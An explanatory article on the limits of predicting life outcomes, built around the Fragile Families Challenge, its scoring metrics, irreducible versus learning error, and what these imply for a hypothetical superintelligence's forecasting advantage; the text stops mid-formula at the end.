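# Limits on Predicting Life Outcomes and Social Events, and What They Imply for Superintelligence

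## How predictability is measured and what a limit on it means

Social prediction means forecasting what will happen to particular people, products or governments, such as whether a family will lose its home, how far a message will spread, or whether a ruler will still hold office next year. Sociologists, political scientists and computer scientists have worked on such forecasts for decades, lately with large datasets and machine learning, and the results have often been poor. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) ask whether this is because the methods and data are still inadequate or because the outcomes are to some extent unpredictable in themselves. With enough effort, researchers will eventually be able to forecast a social outcome that resembles the return of a comet, but even a perfect forecaster can only give the odds for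 one that resembles the roll of a die.

Why forecasts fail matters for an argument about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If today's forecasts fail because the methods are weak, such a system should predict life outcomes and political events far better than anyone does now. But if the world itself limits prediction, the argument goes, the system's advantage in social and political affairs would be smaller than its intelligence suggests. Missing data doesn't fit neatly into either explanation. Reasoning alone can't recover a fact that no one recorded, but someone might still be able to collect it.

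Imprecise claims about accuracy make it harder to judge how predictable events are. Martin and colleagues point out that forecasting a film's revenue a few days ahead is a very different task from predicting next year's blockbuster, and that people still cite success at the easy task as evidence about the hard one. This section therefore begins with how predictability is measured.

### Scoring a forecast

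Researchers test a prediction rule on holdout data, meaning cases whose outcomes the modellers could not see while they built the rule. A flexible model can fit accidents in its training cases, and a test on fresh cases guards against mistaking that for skill. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, used such a test in the Fragile Families Challenge, where 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families and the best scores ran from about 0.05 to 0.2. The score was the holdout R-squared:

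$$R^2_{\text{holdout}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is what happened in case $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar{y}_{\text{train}}$ is the average outcome in the training data. Suppose guessing the average grade for every child gives a mean squared error of 0.50, and a model reduces this to 0.40. The R-squared is then 0.2. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the average scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0, with no lower bound. For example, a model with an error of 0.60 would score −0.2. Because the errors are squared, an R-squared of 0.2 is a smaller improvement than it may sound. The typical miss (the square root of the mean squared error) falls by only about 11 per cent, from 0.71 of a grade point to 0.63.

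Forecasters give probabilities for events that either happen or do not, and the usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, which began in weather forecasting. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Older studies may use a different scale, because the original version ran from 0 to 2, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 on the modern scale and 0.5 on the old one.

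A Brier score means little without the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in the relevant group. A forecaster who always predicts the base rate $q$ scores $q(1-q)$ in the long run (*PredictaBoard*, 2025), which is 0.25 for an event that happens half the time. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)* (Domingue, Rahal and colleagues, 2025) reports a base rate of 6 per cent for eviction in the Challenge's training data, which gives a score of about 0.056. A Brier score of 0.06 would therefore be far better than predicting the base rate for the first event, but slightly worse for eviction.

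Holdout R-squared corrects for this by dividing the model's squared error by that of the base-rate forecast, but Domingue and colleagues argue that its values are still hard to compare across events with different base rates. They propose a measure that converts each set of forecasts into a weighted coin, then calculates how much a gambler who knew the coin for the better forecasts would win per dollar bet at odds set by the coin for the worse ones. In the Challenge, elaborate modelling helped more with evictions than with layoffs by the difference in R-squared, but about twice as much with layoffs as with evictions by the betting measure.

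Calibration is a separate measure of forecast quality. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) shows how little this can guarantee. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance every evening is calibrated, and so is one who always says 0 or 100 per cent and is always right. Calibration distinguishes them only when it is checked on a subset of days, such as the odd-numbered ones.

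The Brier score does separate the two, and its algebra shows why. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the standard breakdown:

$$\text{Brier} = q(1-q) \;-\; \sum_j s_j (r_j - q)^2 \;+\; \sum_j s_j (f_j - r_j)^2$$

In this formula $q$ is the base rate, $s_j$ is the share of forecasts that state the probability $f_j$, and $r_j$ is how often the event followed those forecasts. The first term is the base-rate score, which is 0.25 for both rain forecasters. The second term, called resolution, is the spread of the actual frequencies across the different forecasts. It is zero for the forecaster who always says 50 per cent and 0.25 for the one with the crystal ball. The last term is miscalibration, which is zero for both. Their Brier scores are therefore 0.25 and 0. It also follows that a calibrated forecaster's R-squared is the resolution divided by the base-rate score,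 which will be useful when the event is rare.

Finally, researchers compare complex models with a benchmark, a deliberately simple model, to measure how much the complexity adds. Salganik and colleagues used a regression with four inputs: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or a close proxy. For eviction, the benchmark reached an R-squared of 0.014 and the best submission reached 0.044, so thousands of additional variables and much more sophisticated methods raised R-squared by 0.03.

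### Irreducible error and learning error

*Designing for Prediction* (2026) points out that a modest R-squared on new cases may reflect a weak relationship between inputs and outcome, or a study too limited to recover a strong one. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) use a well-known statistical result to separate these possibilities in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*.

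Take all the people who share the same value on every recorded input. Any prediction rule must give them all the same number, since nothing in the inputs tells them apart, and the number with the smallest expected squared error is their average outcome. Two things can then go wrong. A person's outcome may lie far from the group's average, or the model's number may. Averaged over everyone, the two parts add up exactly:

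$$E\big[(Y - \hat{f}(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{E\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat{f}(X) - E[Y \mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

Irreducible error is the average variance of the outcome $Y$ among people with identical inputs $X$. Learning error is the average squared gap between the fitted model $\hat{f}$ and the best possible prediction from those inputs. Suppose two children have identical inputs but earn grade averages of 2.0 and 3.0. The best prediction for both is 2.5, with a mean squared error of 0.25. A model that predicts 2.7 has an error of 0.29, of which 0.04 is learning error. The other 0.25 is irreducible error, which no model using the same inputs can remove.

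Martin and colleagues show that the best attainable R-squared is 1 minus the share of the outcome's variance that remains once the relevant inputs are known. If the outcome's variance among families with identical records is 80 per cent of its variance in the whole population, no prediction based only on those records can have an R-squared above 0.2.

Better algorithms, larger samples and greater intelligence can reduce only learning error. Lundberg and colleagues define the learning procedure broadly enough to cover human expertise as well as any kind of statistical learning, and the algebra is the same whoever or whatever makes the prediction. With a fixed set of inputs, a superintelligence could at best eliminate the learning error that current methods leave. That error is hard to measure directly, because doing so would require knowing the true average for every group. Researchers disagree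 about whether anyone can show that prediction error has reached its floor.

A model can be well calibrated and still make errors that a better model would avoid. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier model of how far messages spread on Twitter. On average, its predictions matched the actual spread almost perfectly, yet it explained only about a third of the variance in individual cases. They take this as a sign that some of the remaining error comes from randomness in the spreading process. They may well be right, but good calibration is not enough to show it. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always gives a 50 per cent chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, even if the rain is perfectly predictable.

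### The floor depends on the inputs

In the formula, how much error is "irreducible" depends on which inputs are used to predict the outcome. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, give the example of a model that predicts whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area alone. Many houses with the same price and area differ in whether they sell in that time, and no model can separate them using only those two numbers. Adding the location removes much of the "irreducible" uncertainty. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, likewise stress that claims of irreducibility are "entirely conditional on information sets". The irreducible error also depends on the question. They observe that a person's vote is easier to predict for the next election than for the one two elections later, and that predicting whether someone will have a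 child is a different problem from predicting when.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that only a richer kind of data can reduce. In a family survey, interviewing ten times as many families reduces learning error, but only asking each family something new can lower the floor, which is the error that would remain however many families were interviewed.

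However, each added input divides the population into smaller groups of people with identical inputs, which leaves fewer cases from which to learn each group's average. Learning error can therefore rise as irreducible error falls. Intelligence could matter a good deal here. A system that better understood how the inputs combine would need fewer examples, and could learn from records too detailed for present methods to use. It might also have better ideas about what to measure. None of this contradicts the formula, which implies only that more thought about the same inputs cannot reduce the irreducible error. "The same inputs" is meant strictly. If a model's inputs are survey answers coded into columns, an analyst who goes back to the interview recordings has new inputs.

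Individual risks have the same dependence. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) reviews evidence from medicine that valid methods can assign very different risks to the same patient when they use different risk factors. A patient belongs to many groups at once, and each has its own rate. Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. An insurer can match Sam to others by age, sex and smoking, then by diet and exercise, and the figure may change at every step until Sam is the only person left in the group. Dawid finds little reason to assume that the figure stabilizes along the way. Below, "true risk" therefore means the frequency among people who share the stated inputs.

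### Low scores for rare events

Suppose that half of a population has a true eviction risk of 5 per cent and the other half 15 per cent, and that a forecaster knows exactly who is in which half. The base rate is 10 per cent, so the base-rate forecast scores 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The forecaster scores 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 on the safer half and 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 on the other, an average of 0.0875. The R-squared is 1 − 0.0875/0.09, or about 0.03.

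Learning error is zero in this example, so a superintelligence with the same inputs would also have an R-squared of 0.03. The forecasts still identify one group with three times the eviction risk of the other, though an R-squared this low is usually taken to mean that the forecaster knows almost nothing. Among 1,000 families, about 100 will be evicted, 75 of them in the riskier half. A housing charity that can visit 500 families would reach 75 of those 100 by following the forecasts and about 50 by choosing at random.

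The score is low because the individual outcomes remain almost as uncertain as before. Even in the riskier half, 85 per cent of families keep their homes, so the most accurate yes-or-no prediction for every family is still "no eviction", as it would be without the forecasts. The breakdown of the Brier score gives the same result. Each group's risk is 5 percentage points from the average, so the resolution is 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, against a base-rate score of 0.09. For a rare event, risks that vary only within a low range cannot produce a large R-squared. To reach 0.5 at this base rate, a forecaster would need, for example, a list of 18 per cent of the families that included every family later evicted, so that more than half of those listed lost their homes.

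A new measurement can change the limit on prediction. Suppose records of unpaid rent split the riskier half of the families into two equal groups, with risks of 2 and 28 per cent. The best possible Brier score drops from 0.0875 to about 0.079 and the R-squared rises to 0.12, even though the families and their outcomes are the same as before.

The arithmetic also shows that the Challenge's best eviction model was more informative than its R-squared of 0.044 suggests. At a base rate of 6 per cent, that score implies that actual eviction rates had a standard deviation of roughly 5 percentage points across the model's forecasts, nearly as large as the base rate. How useful such forecasts are depends on what they are used for. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) examines programmes that try to find the people most in need of help. In a simple model with a continuous outcome,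 a small improvement in prediction does the most good when R-squared is either low or high. Over much of the range between, the programme often gains more from screening more people than from improving its predictions.

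## The Fragile Families Challenge

The eviction scores above come from the Fragile Families Challenge, an open competition that Matthew Salganik and three other sociologists at Princeton University ran in 2017. They gave researchers detailed records of several thousand American families and asked them to predict six outcomes at about the time the child turned 15. The predictions were poor. In an interview with Maffeo and Rudin, *Prediction, Machine Learning, and Individual Lives* (2020), Salganik said he had been "really, really surprised" by the scores and still did not know what to make of them.

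### The common task method

The Challenge used the common task method, in which many teams predict the same outcomes from the same data and the organizer scores them all in the same way on cases that none of them has seen. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the method's rise to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA had funded early AI research on the basis of very large promises. In 1966, for example, two leading researchers asked a group of students to build much of an artificial visual system in one summer. By the late 1980s the agency wanted to know whether its projects were making progress, so it set narrow tasks, published training data and tested the results on hidden cases. The method can reveal success as well as failure. In a long-running protein structure prediction contest that uses it, one group's models did so much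 better than all earlier ones that two of the group's members shared a Nobel Prize in 2024.

If Salganik had tried to predict the outcomes alone and failed, critics could have blamed his machine learning skills or his choice of technique. That objection is much harder to make against 160 teams. Garip (2020) adds in *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us* that teams working separately would probably never have published such disappointing results, so nobody would have known how common they were. A high score would also have been credible, because testing on hidden cases exposes overfitting and a fixed metric stops researchers from choosing the measure that makes their model look best.

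However, the method does not guard against problems that all the teams share. If the data cover too few families or leave out something important, every team will do badly for the same reason.

### Families, variables and outcomes

The data came from a study that has followed children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000. Its designers wanted to understand families formed by unmarried parents, so they included a disproportionate number of them. Interviewers spoke to the parents at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, and later also to teachers and the children. They visited homes, tested children's vocabulary, measured height and weight, and took notes on the neighbourhood. The Challenge's version of the data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each from birth to age 9.

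The dataset had about 55 million cells, of which 73 per cent were empty. Many of the gaps were intentional, because respondents skipped questions that their earlier answers had made irrelevant. Missed interviews left about 17 per cent of all cells empty, and refusals or "don't know" answers left less than 1 per cent empty.

The contest was possible because interviewers had already collected the age-15 data but outside researchers did not yet have access to them. The organizers released the six outcomes for half of the families (2,121) as training data. They used another 530 families to score predictions on a public leaderboard, where teams could check their progress, and kept the remaining 1,591 as holdout data for scoring at the end. Some families in the leaderboard set had no recorded outcome, so the organizers filled those gaps with random draws. Because no model could predict these draws,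 a team that seemed to do so must have tuned its predictions to the leaderboard.

This task was easier than real forecasting because the teams knew how 2,121 of the families were doing when the children were 15 before they predicted the others. If layoffs had become more common since the age-9 interviews, the teams could have seen it in the training data, whereas someone forecasting from the age-9 data alone would have had to anticipate the change.

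### Results

Salganik and colleagues received 457 applications and valid submissions from 160 teams. The table gives the best score for each outcome and the number of training families for which that outcome was known.

| Outcome at age 15 | How the study measured it | Training families with a known outcome | Best holdout R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | Caregiver's answers to 11 questions, such as whether the family had gone hungry or lost its electricity for lack of money | 1,459 | 0.23 |
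| Grade point average | Child's report of latest grades in four subjects | 1,165 | 0.19 |
| Grit | Child's agreement with four statements about perseverance | 1,418 | 0.06 |
| Eviction | Caregiver's report of an eviction for non-payment since the age-9 interview | 1,459 | about 0.05 |
| Job training | Caregiver's report of taking part | 1,461 | about 0.05 |
| Layoff | Caregiver's report of a layoff since the age-9 interview | 1,277 | 0.03 |

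Even these scores are probably a little too high, because the organizers used the same holdout data to pick the best of 160 submissions and to score it.

The four-input benchmark model came close to the best submission on every outcome and beat many of the others. Some complex models fitted the training families almost perfectly but scored near zero on the holdout families. Salganik and colleagues advise governments considering a complex model to find out first whether it predicts better than a simple model or an expert, and whether the gain is worth the cost of building and checking it.

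### What the teams tried

The scores were low even though participants' methods differed at almost every step. In 2019 the journal *Socius* published 12 articles by participants in a special collection. Caitlin Ahearn and Jennie Brand, who worked on layoffs, started with no variables and added those that earlier research had found relevant. Diana Stanescu, Erik Wang and Soichiro Yamauchi started with all 12,942 variables and discarded those with many gaps or little variation, which left 4,187. They then cut the list to 339 with LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful variables to exactly zero. Thomas Davidson trained a neural network to predict grades. Anna Filippova and colleagues surveyed experts about which variables mattered and combined the answers with automatic selection, but the experts' answers added very little accuracy. The teams that compared simple and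 elaborate ways of filling in missing data found no large difference between them.

*Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues, 2018) describes the entries of the most successful group. The group used existing methods, including gradient-boosted trees, which build many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Their processed data had more than 20,000 variables. They came first for grades, grit and layoff, third for job training, eighth for material hardship and eleventh for eviction.

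Complex models also proved hard to check. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin that the organizers often could not reproduce the results in the special collection, even with the teams' code and data. This does not cast doubt on the Challenge's scores, because the organizers calculated them from the predictions the teams uploaded. But failure to reproduce results would be a serious problem for a court or welfare agency that relied on such a model.

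### Why the submissions failed together

The submissions used a variety of methods but made very similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. The organizers also tried combining the submissions, which often improves forecasts, but this improved accuracy only slightly.

The algebra of averaging explains why. Suppose $K$ models make predictions $f_1, \dots, f_K$ for a family whose outcome is $y$, and let $\bar{f}$ be their average. Then

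$$(\bar{f} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (f_k - y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (f_k - \bar{f})^2$$

The squared error of the average prediction equals the models' mean squared error minus the variance of their predictions, so averaging helps only to the extent that the predictions differ. If two models predict grade averages of 2.9 and 3.1 for a child whose actual average is 2.0, their mean squared error is 1.01, and averaging the predictions reduces it to 1.00. If they predict 1.5 and 3.1, their mean squared error is 0.73, and the average prediction of 2.3 has a squared error of 0.09. The submissions to the Challenge were much more like the first pair.

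The teams also made their largest errors on the same families. Within each outcome, the size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. Garip wonders whether the surveys miss something essential about these families. They may, but the shared errors are only weak evidence for it. The hardest cases were mostly far from the average: children with unusually high or low grades, and families that did experience an eviction or a layoff. The same pattern would appear if 160 teams forecast a raffle in which 6 per cent of tickets win. Every sensible team would give each ticket about a 6 per cent chance, so all of them would be badly wrong about the winners and nearly right about the losers. Error would depend almost entirely on the ticket, even though nothing distinguished the winning tickets before the draw.

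Because the teams' predictions were similar, Salganik suspected that no approach would do substantially better on this task with these data, though he said he would be happy to be proved wrong. The predictions would be similar if all 160 teams had come close to the best possible prediction, but also if the training sample was too small for any of their methods. Careful modellers who can't tell a real pattern from chance keep their predictions close to the average, so their predictions will be similar even if there are more patterns to find.

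### Does the result show a limit?

Freiesleben and Zezulka use the Challenge as a case study of what a benchmark score can establish. With a random holdout sample of reasonable size, the scores show how well these models would predict outcomes for other families from the same population. The claim that life outcomes are unpredictable depends on further assumptions, including that the sample was large enough to learn from and that no important input was missing, both of which are hard to defend here.

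Garip suggests that the data may be too limited for machine learning to show its strengths. Only 1,165 of the training families had a known grade average. At a base rate of 6 per cent, the training data contained fewer than 90 evictions. From these, the teams had to learn which of nearly 13,000 variables mattered and how they interact. The organizers saw the sample size differently. When Salganik remarked that the Challenge had only 4,000 families, Sara McLanahan, who had helped lead the family study since the late 1990s, replied, "Matt, that's 4000 families." Keeping that many families in a study for 15 years is a remarkable achievement, but 4,000 is still a small sample for a flexible model.

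Going from four variables to 13,000 raised accuracy only a little. This may be because the other variables contain little information, or because the teams had too few examples to extract it. A thousand families are enough for a regression with four inputs to learn nearly all it needs, but not for a model with thousands. The small gain is therefore weaker support than it seems for Salganik's doubt that more variables would help much. In the terms of the previous section, the Challenge measured total error but not how much of it was learning error.

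Most of the organizers' choices mattered less than one might expect. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes instead of six, ranging from school suspensions to how often the child ate breakfast. They spent hundreds of hours preparing the data, using better documentation than the Challenge's teams had, and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the complex procedure was usually only slightly more accurate than a very simple one. For the Challenge's six outcomes, the accuracy was similar to that of the best submissions.

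So the six outcomes the organizers chose were not unusually hard to predict. Whether a larger sample would help remains open, because Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half of the families, again 2,121. They also limited each model to 50 inputs, so they could have missed a weak signal spread over thousands of variables. Neither study therefore sets an upper limit on what a far better learner, such as a superintelligence, could predict from the same data. But both show that a great deal of ordinary effort with standard methods improves predictions very little.

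The files lacked some relevant facts. The organizers removed genetic and geographic data to protect the families' privacy, so no team knew which city or neighbourhood a family lived in. The last inputs also dated from about six years before the outcomes, so they could not show whether a parent had since divorced, fallen ill or changed jobs. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, raises the possibility that lives are inherently unpredictable over such a gap. Even if that is right, it would be a limit on forecasts six years ahead, and an interview at age 14 might have made many of the outcomes much easier to predict.

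All six outcomes are self-reported, so they contain errors. A child may misremember a grade, and a caregiver may prefer not to mention an eviction. If random mistakes make up a fifth of the variance in reported grades, then even someone who knew every child's true grades could not score above 0.8. But mistakes alone can't explain the result, because they would have to make up about 80 per cent of the variance to limit a perfect forecaster to 0.19. Teenagers surely remember their grades more accurately than that.

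*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of research on prediction, attributes part of the failure to the rarity of some outcomes. Rarity helps explain the low score for eviction, as discussed earlier, but it explains less about the other low scores. Roughly a fifth of caregivers reported a layoff and about a quarter reported job training, yet layoff had the lowest score. Grit is measured on a scale, so every child has a value, yet its best score was only 0.06.

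Salganik and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion than some of their readers have. They report "practical limits to the predictability of life outcomes in some settings", and say their evidence covers six outcomes, one study's variables and one group of people. They expect predictability to vary with the outcome, the data source, the time gap and the population. Later challenges have used much larger datasets, which is the most direct way to test whether the small sample caused the poor predictions.

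### Understanding and prediction

By 2020, researchers had published more than 750 journal articles based on the family study. Many social scientists believe this work has taught them a lot about how children and families develop, yet researchers could not make accurate predictions from the same data. Salganik and colleagues call this the "understanding/prediction paradox" and offer three ways to resolve it.

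One response is to accept that the understanding was poor all along. Anyone who measures understanding by the ability to predict has to draw this conclusion. The Challenge gives the conclusion some support, because it also failed to produce new insights. Researchers regularly use only a small part of the 13,000 variables, and Salganik had hoped that the teams would discover important ones that had been neglected, but none had clearly emerged by the time of the interview.

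Another response is to deny that prediction is a good measure of understanding. Researchers can describe the wealth gap between Black and white Americans accurately without being able to predict any one person's wealth, and they can show that something has an effect without being able to say how a particular life will turn out. Suppose a tutoring programme raises grades by 0.2 of a point and reaches half of the children, chosen at random. A large enough trial would establish the effect. But the programme would account for only 0.01 of a total variance of about 0.43, so knowing which children were tutored would add about 0.02 to the R-squared. An effect can therefore be real, well understood and useful to a government, yet hardly improve predictions for individuals. Garip takes a similar view, and adds that even perfect predictions would not tell researchers what causes an outcome or how to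 change it.

This reply is a valid defense of many of the 750 articles, but it does not help anyone predict what will happen to a particular family. It also does not explain why the known causes together leave so much of the variation between families unexplained.

The remaining possibility is that existing theories are correct but incomplete, because they do not explain why life outcomes are hard to predict even with good data. Meteorologists can explain why the weather is hard to predict far ahead, and economists can do the same for share prices, so they are not surprised when long-range forecasts fail. Sociologists have no comparable explanation for life outcomes. To look for one, the organizers used the Challenge's best predictions to find children who were doing much better or worse than expected, then interviewed them and their parents.

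## Why the families' outcomes were hard to predict

To find out what the surveys and models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They focused on the child's grade point average at age 15, measured on a scale from 1.00 to 4.00. The best model's predictions of it had an R-squared of 0.19.

### Choosing and interviewing the families

*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), the study's working paper, describes how the researchers used the best model's errors to choose which families to visit. They took the holdout children from three cities and divided those in each city into three equal groups by predicted grades. From each group they chose the child whose grades most exceeded the prediction, the child whose grades fell furthest below it, and, for comparison, three more at random from across the range of remaining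 errors. Of the 45 families selected, seven refused, could not arrange a time or never replied, and the team found substitutes for two. The five missing families were disproportionately those of children who had done worse than predicted, so the final 40 slightly under-represent such children.

Two researchers attended each interview. The one who led it did not know the child's grades at 15 or how wrong the prediction had been, so they could not steer the conversation towards an explanation. The other knew both and asked follow-up questions at the end. The researchers interviewed 39 young adults and 34 caregivers separately, and promised not to share the young adults' answers with their parents. Each young adult reconstructed a timeline of their homes and schools and described a typical school day at different ages. The interviewers asked most about ages 9 to 15, which the model's inputs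 did not cover.

### Four children

*The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) describes Bella, whose parents had both finished high school, had married soon after her birth and had steady jobs. Her mother remembered a "nice and friendly" child who went to school and played. The model predicted a grade average of 3.06, but her actual average was 1.50, and she later dropped out of school. Her father had died unexpectedly between the two surveys. Bella spoke mostly about what happened to her mother: "When he passed away, she checked out." Her mother became depressed, and Bella and her brother more or less looked after themselves.

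Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. During the one term that the age-15 survey asked about, he worked in the basement and often played video games instead. His grade average was 1.75, while the predicted average was 3.15. His mother then stopped letting him work in the basement, and he said he got As in all his other years.

Lola did better than predicted, with 3.75 rather than 3.04. When she was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities that put the family at risk. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents let the family use their address to enrol her in a better school, and later rebuilt their basement so that she and her mother could move in.

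At age 9, Hennessey had said in the survey that she felt "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. In the interview, she described physical fights and said her mother ignored her when she needed help and sometimes threw her out or called the police. She failed eighth grade, and her grade point average at 15 was 1.25, compared with a predicted 2.71.

The squared error for Bella is about 2.4, roughly seven times the best model's average, so a few children like her add a lot to the total error. The model's prediction of Lola's grades was off by 0.71 of a point, only slightly more than its typical error of about 0.6.

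These stories may be too persuasive. People looking back on a bad year at school can usually find a reason for it, and the children knew how they had done, even though the lead interviewer did not. Many children lose a parent without their grades falling. Forty families are enough to discover kinds of causes, but far too few to estimate how much of the error each kind explains. *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course* (Sage, van de Rijt and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for these explanations. It reviews a small but growing body of research and reports that unexpected events are a likely cause of unpredictability.

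### Sources of irreducible error

Lundberg and colleagues describe three sources of irreducible error, the variation in outcomes among people with identical records, and say there may be others.

The death of Bella's father and Charles's term in the basement both came after the age-9 survey, when the model's inputs were measured. The prediction for Bella still allowed for the average risk of losing a parent, because it estimated the average outcome for children with similar records, some of whom would also lose a parent.

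Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 3 per cent of children lose a parent between the ages of 9 and 15, that this lowers their grades by a full point, and that nothing in the records indicates which children it will happen to. These deaths would then contribute 0.03 × 0.97 × 1², or about 0.03, to a total variance in grades of about 0.43. A forecaster who knew of every such death in advance could raise the best R-squared by about 0.07, from 0.19 to about 0.26. That is a large gain from a single fact, but most of the variance would still be unexplained. If later events explain most of the remaining error, there must be many kinds of them, and most will be less dramatic than a death.

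Charles's low grades also depended on which term the survey asked about. The basement would barely have affected his average over all his years of high school. Cantrell and colleagues expected composite outcomes, which combine several survey answers, to be easier to predict because accidents that affect single measurements should partly cancel out. They found a median R-squared of 0.06 for composite outcomes and 0.02 for other outcomes. The difference is in the expected direction, but both figures are very low.

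**Facts that nobody recorded.** Much of the help Lola received came early enough for a survey to have asked about it. But the interviews did not produce a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Different things mattered for different children. One boy, for example, had a landlord who built a gym in the family's basement because the boy was interested in fitness. A general question about helpful adults might cover both the landlord and Lola's neighbour, but it would also cover many adults who made no difference to anyone's grades.

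**The survey recorded some facts imperfectly.** When asked about her mother, Hennessey chose "not very close". The model could not distinguish her from other children who chose that answer, including those whose relationships were merely cool, so its prediction reflected the average for all of them. More answer options or a few follow-up questions would have helped.

### Why the best rule is hard to learn

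A model may predict much less accurately than the best possible rule using the same inputs. Lundberg and colleagues attribute this learning error to having many inputs but few families and little expert knowledge of how the inputs combine.

A survey with only ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible sets of answers. The Challenge's training data had 1,165 families with a known grade average, so there would be about one child for each set. Suppose grades vary by 0.35 among children with the same answers. If a model predicts each new child's grades from the one training child with the same answers, it adds a learning error of another 0.35, because that child may be as unusual as the new one. The total error of 0.70 is much worse than the 0.43 from guessing the overall average for everyone.

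The model could instead raise or lower its predicted grade by a fixed amount for each answer, whatever the other answers are. Only 11 numbers then have to be estimated from all 1,165 children, and the error from having a limited sample falls to roughly 0.35 × 11/1,165, or 0.003. But the effect of one answer may depend on the others. A demanding school might help a child who has support at home and harm one who does not, yet this model would adjust both children's predicted grades by the same amount. The abstract of *Why life outcomes are hard to predict* lists complex interactions between people and their circumstances among four reasons why prediction is difficult. A simple model misses these interactions, and a flexible model can represent them but needs many similar cases to learn them, so both can have learning error.

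The real survey had 12,942 variables. Lundberg and colleagues suppose that an expert could reduce them to 1,000 and rule out interactions among more than two. That still leaves 1,000 individual effects and 499,500 pairwise interactions to estimate, or more than 400 unknown quantities for every training family with known grades. Methods such as LASSO can set most of these to zero, but with so few families they will often set the wrong ones to zero. A great deal of knowledge from outside the data could make up for the shortage of families, but Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone has such knowledge about how people's lives unfold.

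Researchers' choices may also make outcomes harder to predict. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), a paper on medical forecasts, notes that modellers differ in their knowledge of the subject and their preferred methods. These differences probably mattered little in the Challenge, because the 160 teams' predictions were so similar.

However, the number of possible combinations can overstate how hard an outcome is to learn. Height, for example, follows a simple rule. Cantrell and colleagues predicted the teenagers' measured height with an R-squared of 0.62, and a model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 did just as well as their elaborate procedure. The caregiver's household income was also among the ten most predictable of their 484 outcomes, with an R-squared of 0.53. Lundberg and colleagues expect such exceptions to poor predictability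 when an earlier value of the outcome provides most of the information, or when the forecast is for only a day or so ahead.

Grades at 15 have no such close predecessor, because the study did not ask about grade averages at age 9 or earlier. But this can't fully explain why teenagers are hard to predict. Cantrell and colleagues found a median R-squared of 0.11 for outcomes about parents and 0.02 for outcomes about the young people themselves. Parents remained more predictable when the comparison covered only outcomes that earlier surveys had measured. Adolescents may change more than adults do, although the data cannot rule out other explanations.

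### What more data or better methods could change

"More data" can mean more families or more facts about each family. The table shows how each of these, and a better algorithm, could affect a forecast made when the child is 9.

| Source of error | More families | Better or additional measurement | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after age 9 | No help | Helps only where there are early signs of the event | No help |
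| Facts that nobody recorded | No help | Helps, but adds to what the model must learn | No help |
| Facts recorded imperfectly | No help | Helps | No help |
| Learning error | Helps | Helps if one good measure can replace many weak ones | Helps |

A better algorithm can reduce the error in only one row of the table, and the interviews do not show how much of the total error that row accounts for. With the same surveys, a much more capable learner could improve greatly on the Challenge's scores if that row accounts for most of the error, but would improve on them only slightly if most of it comes from the other sources.

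### Can poor predictions reveal a limit?

*The Unpredictability of Life* (2024), a Nautilus article about the interviews, reported that they pointed to "a fundamental limit on our ability to foretell the complexities of life". The study's claim is narrower, because its irreducible error applies only to a particular outcome and set of inputs. But Lundberg told the magazine that no computational method could improve the prediction when something like a parent's death intervenes.

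Yan and Rahal object even to the narrower wording, because readers may conclude that better predictions are impossible and that policies relying on them have no future. They write the outcome as

$$y = f^*(x_{\text{true}}) + \varepsilon$$

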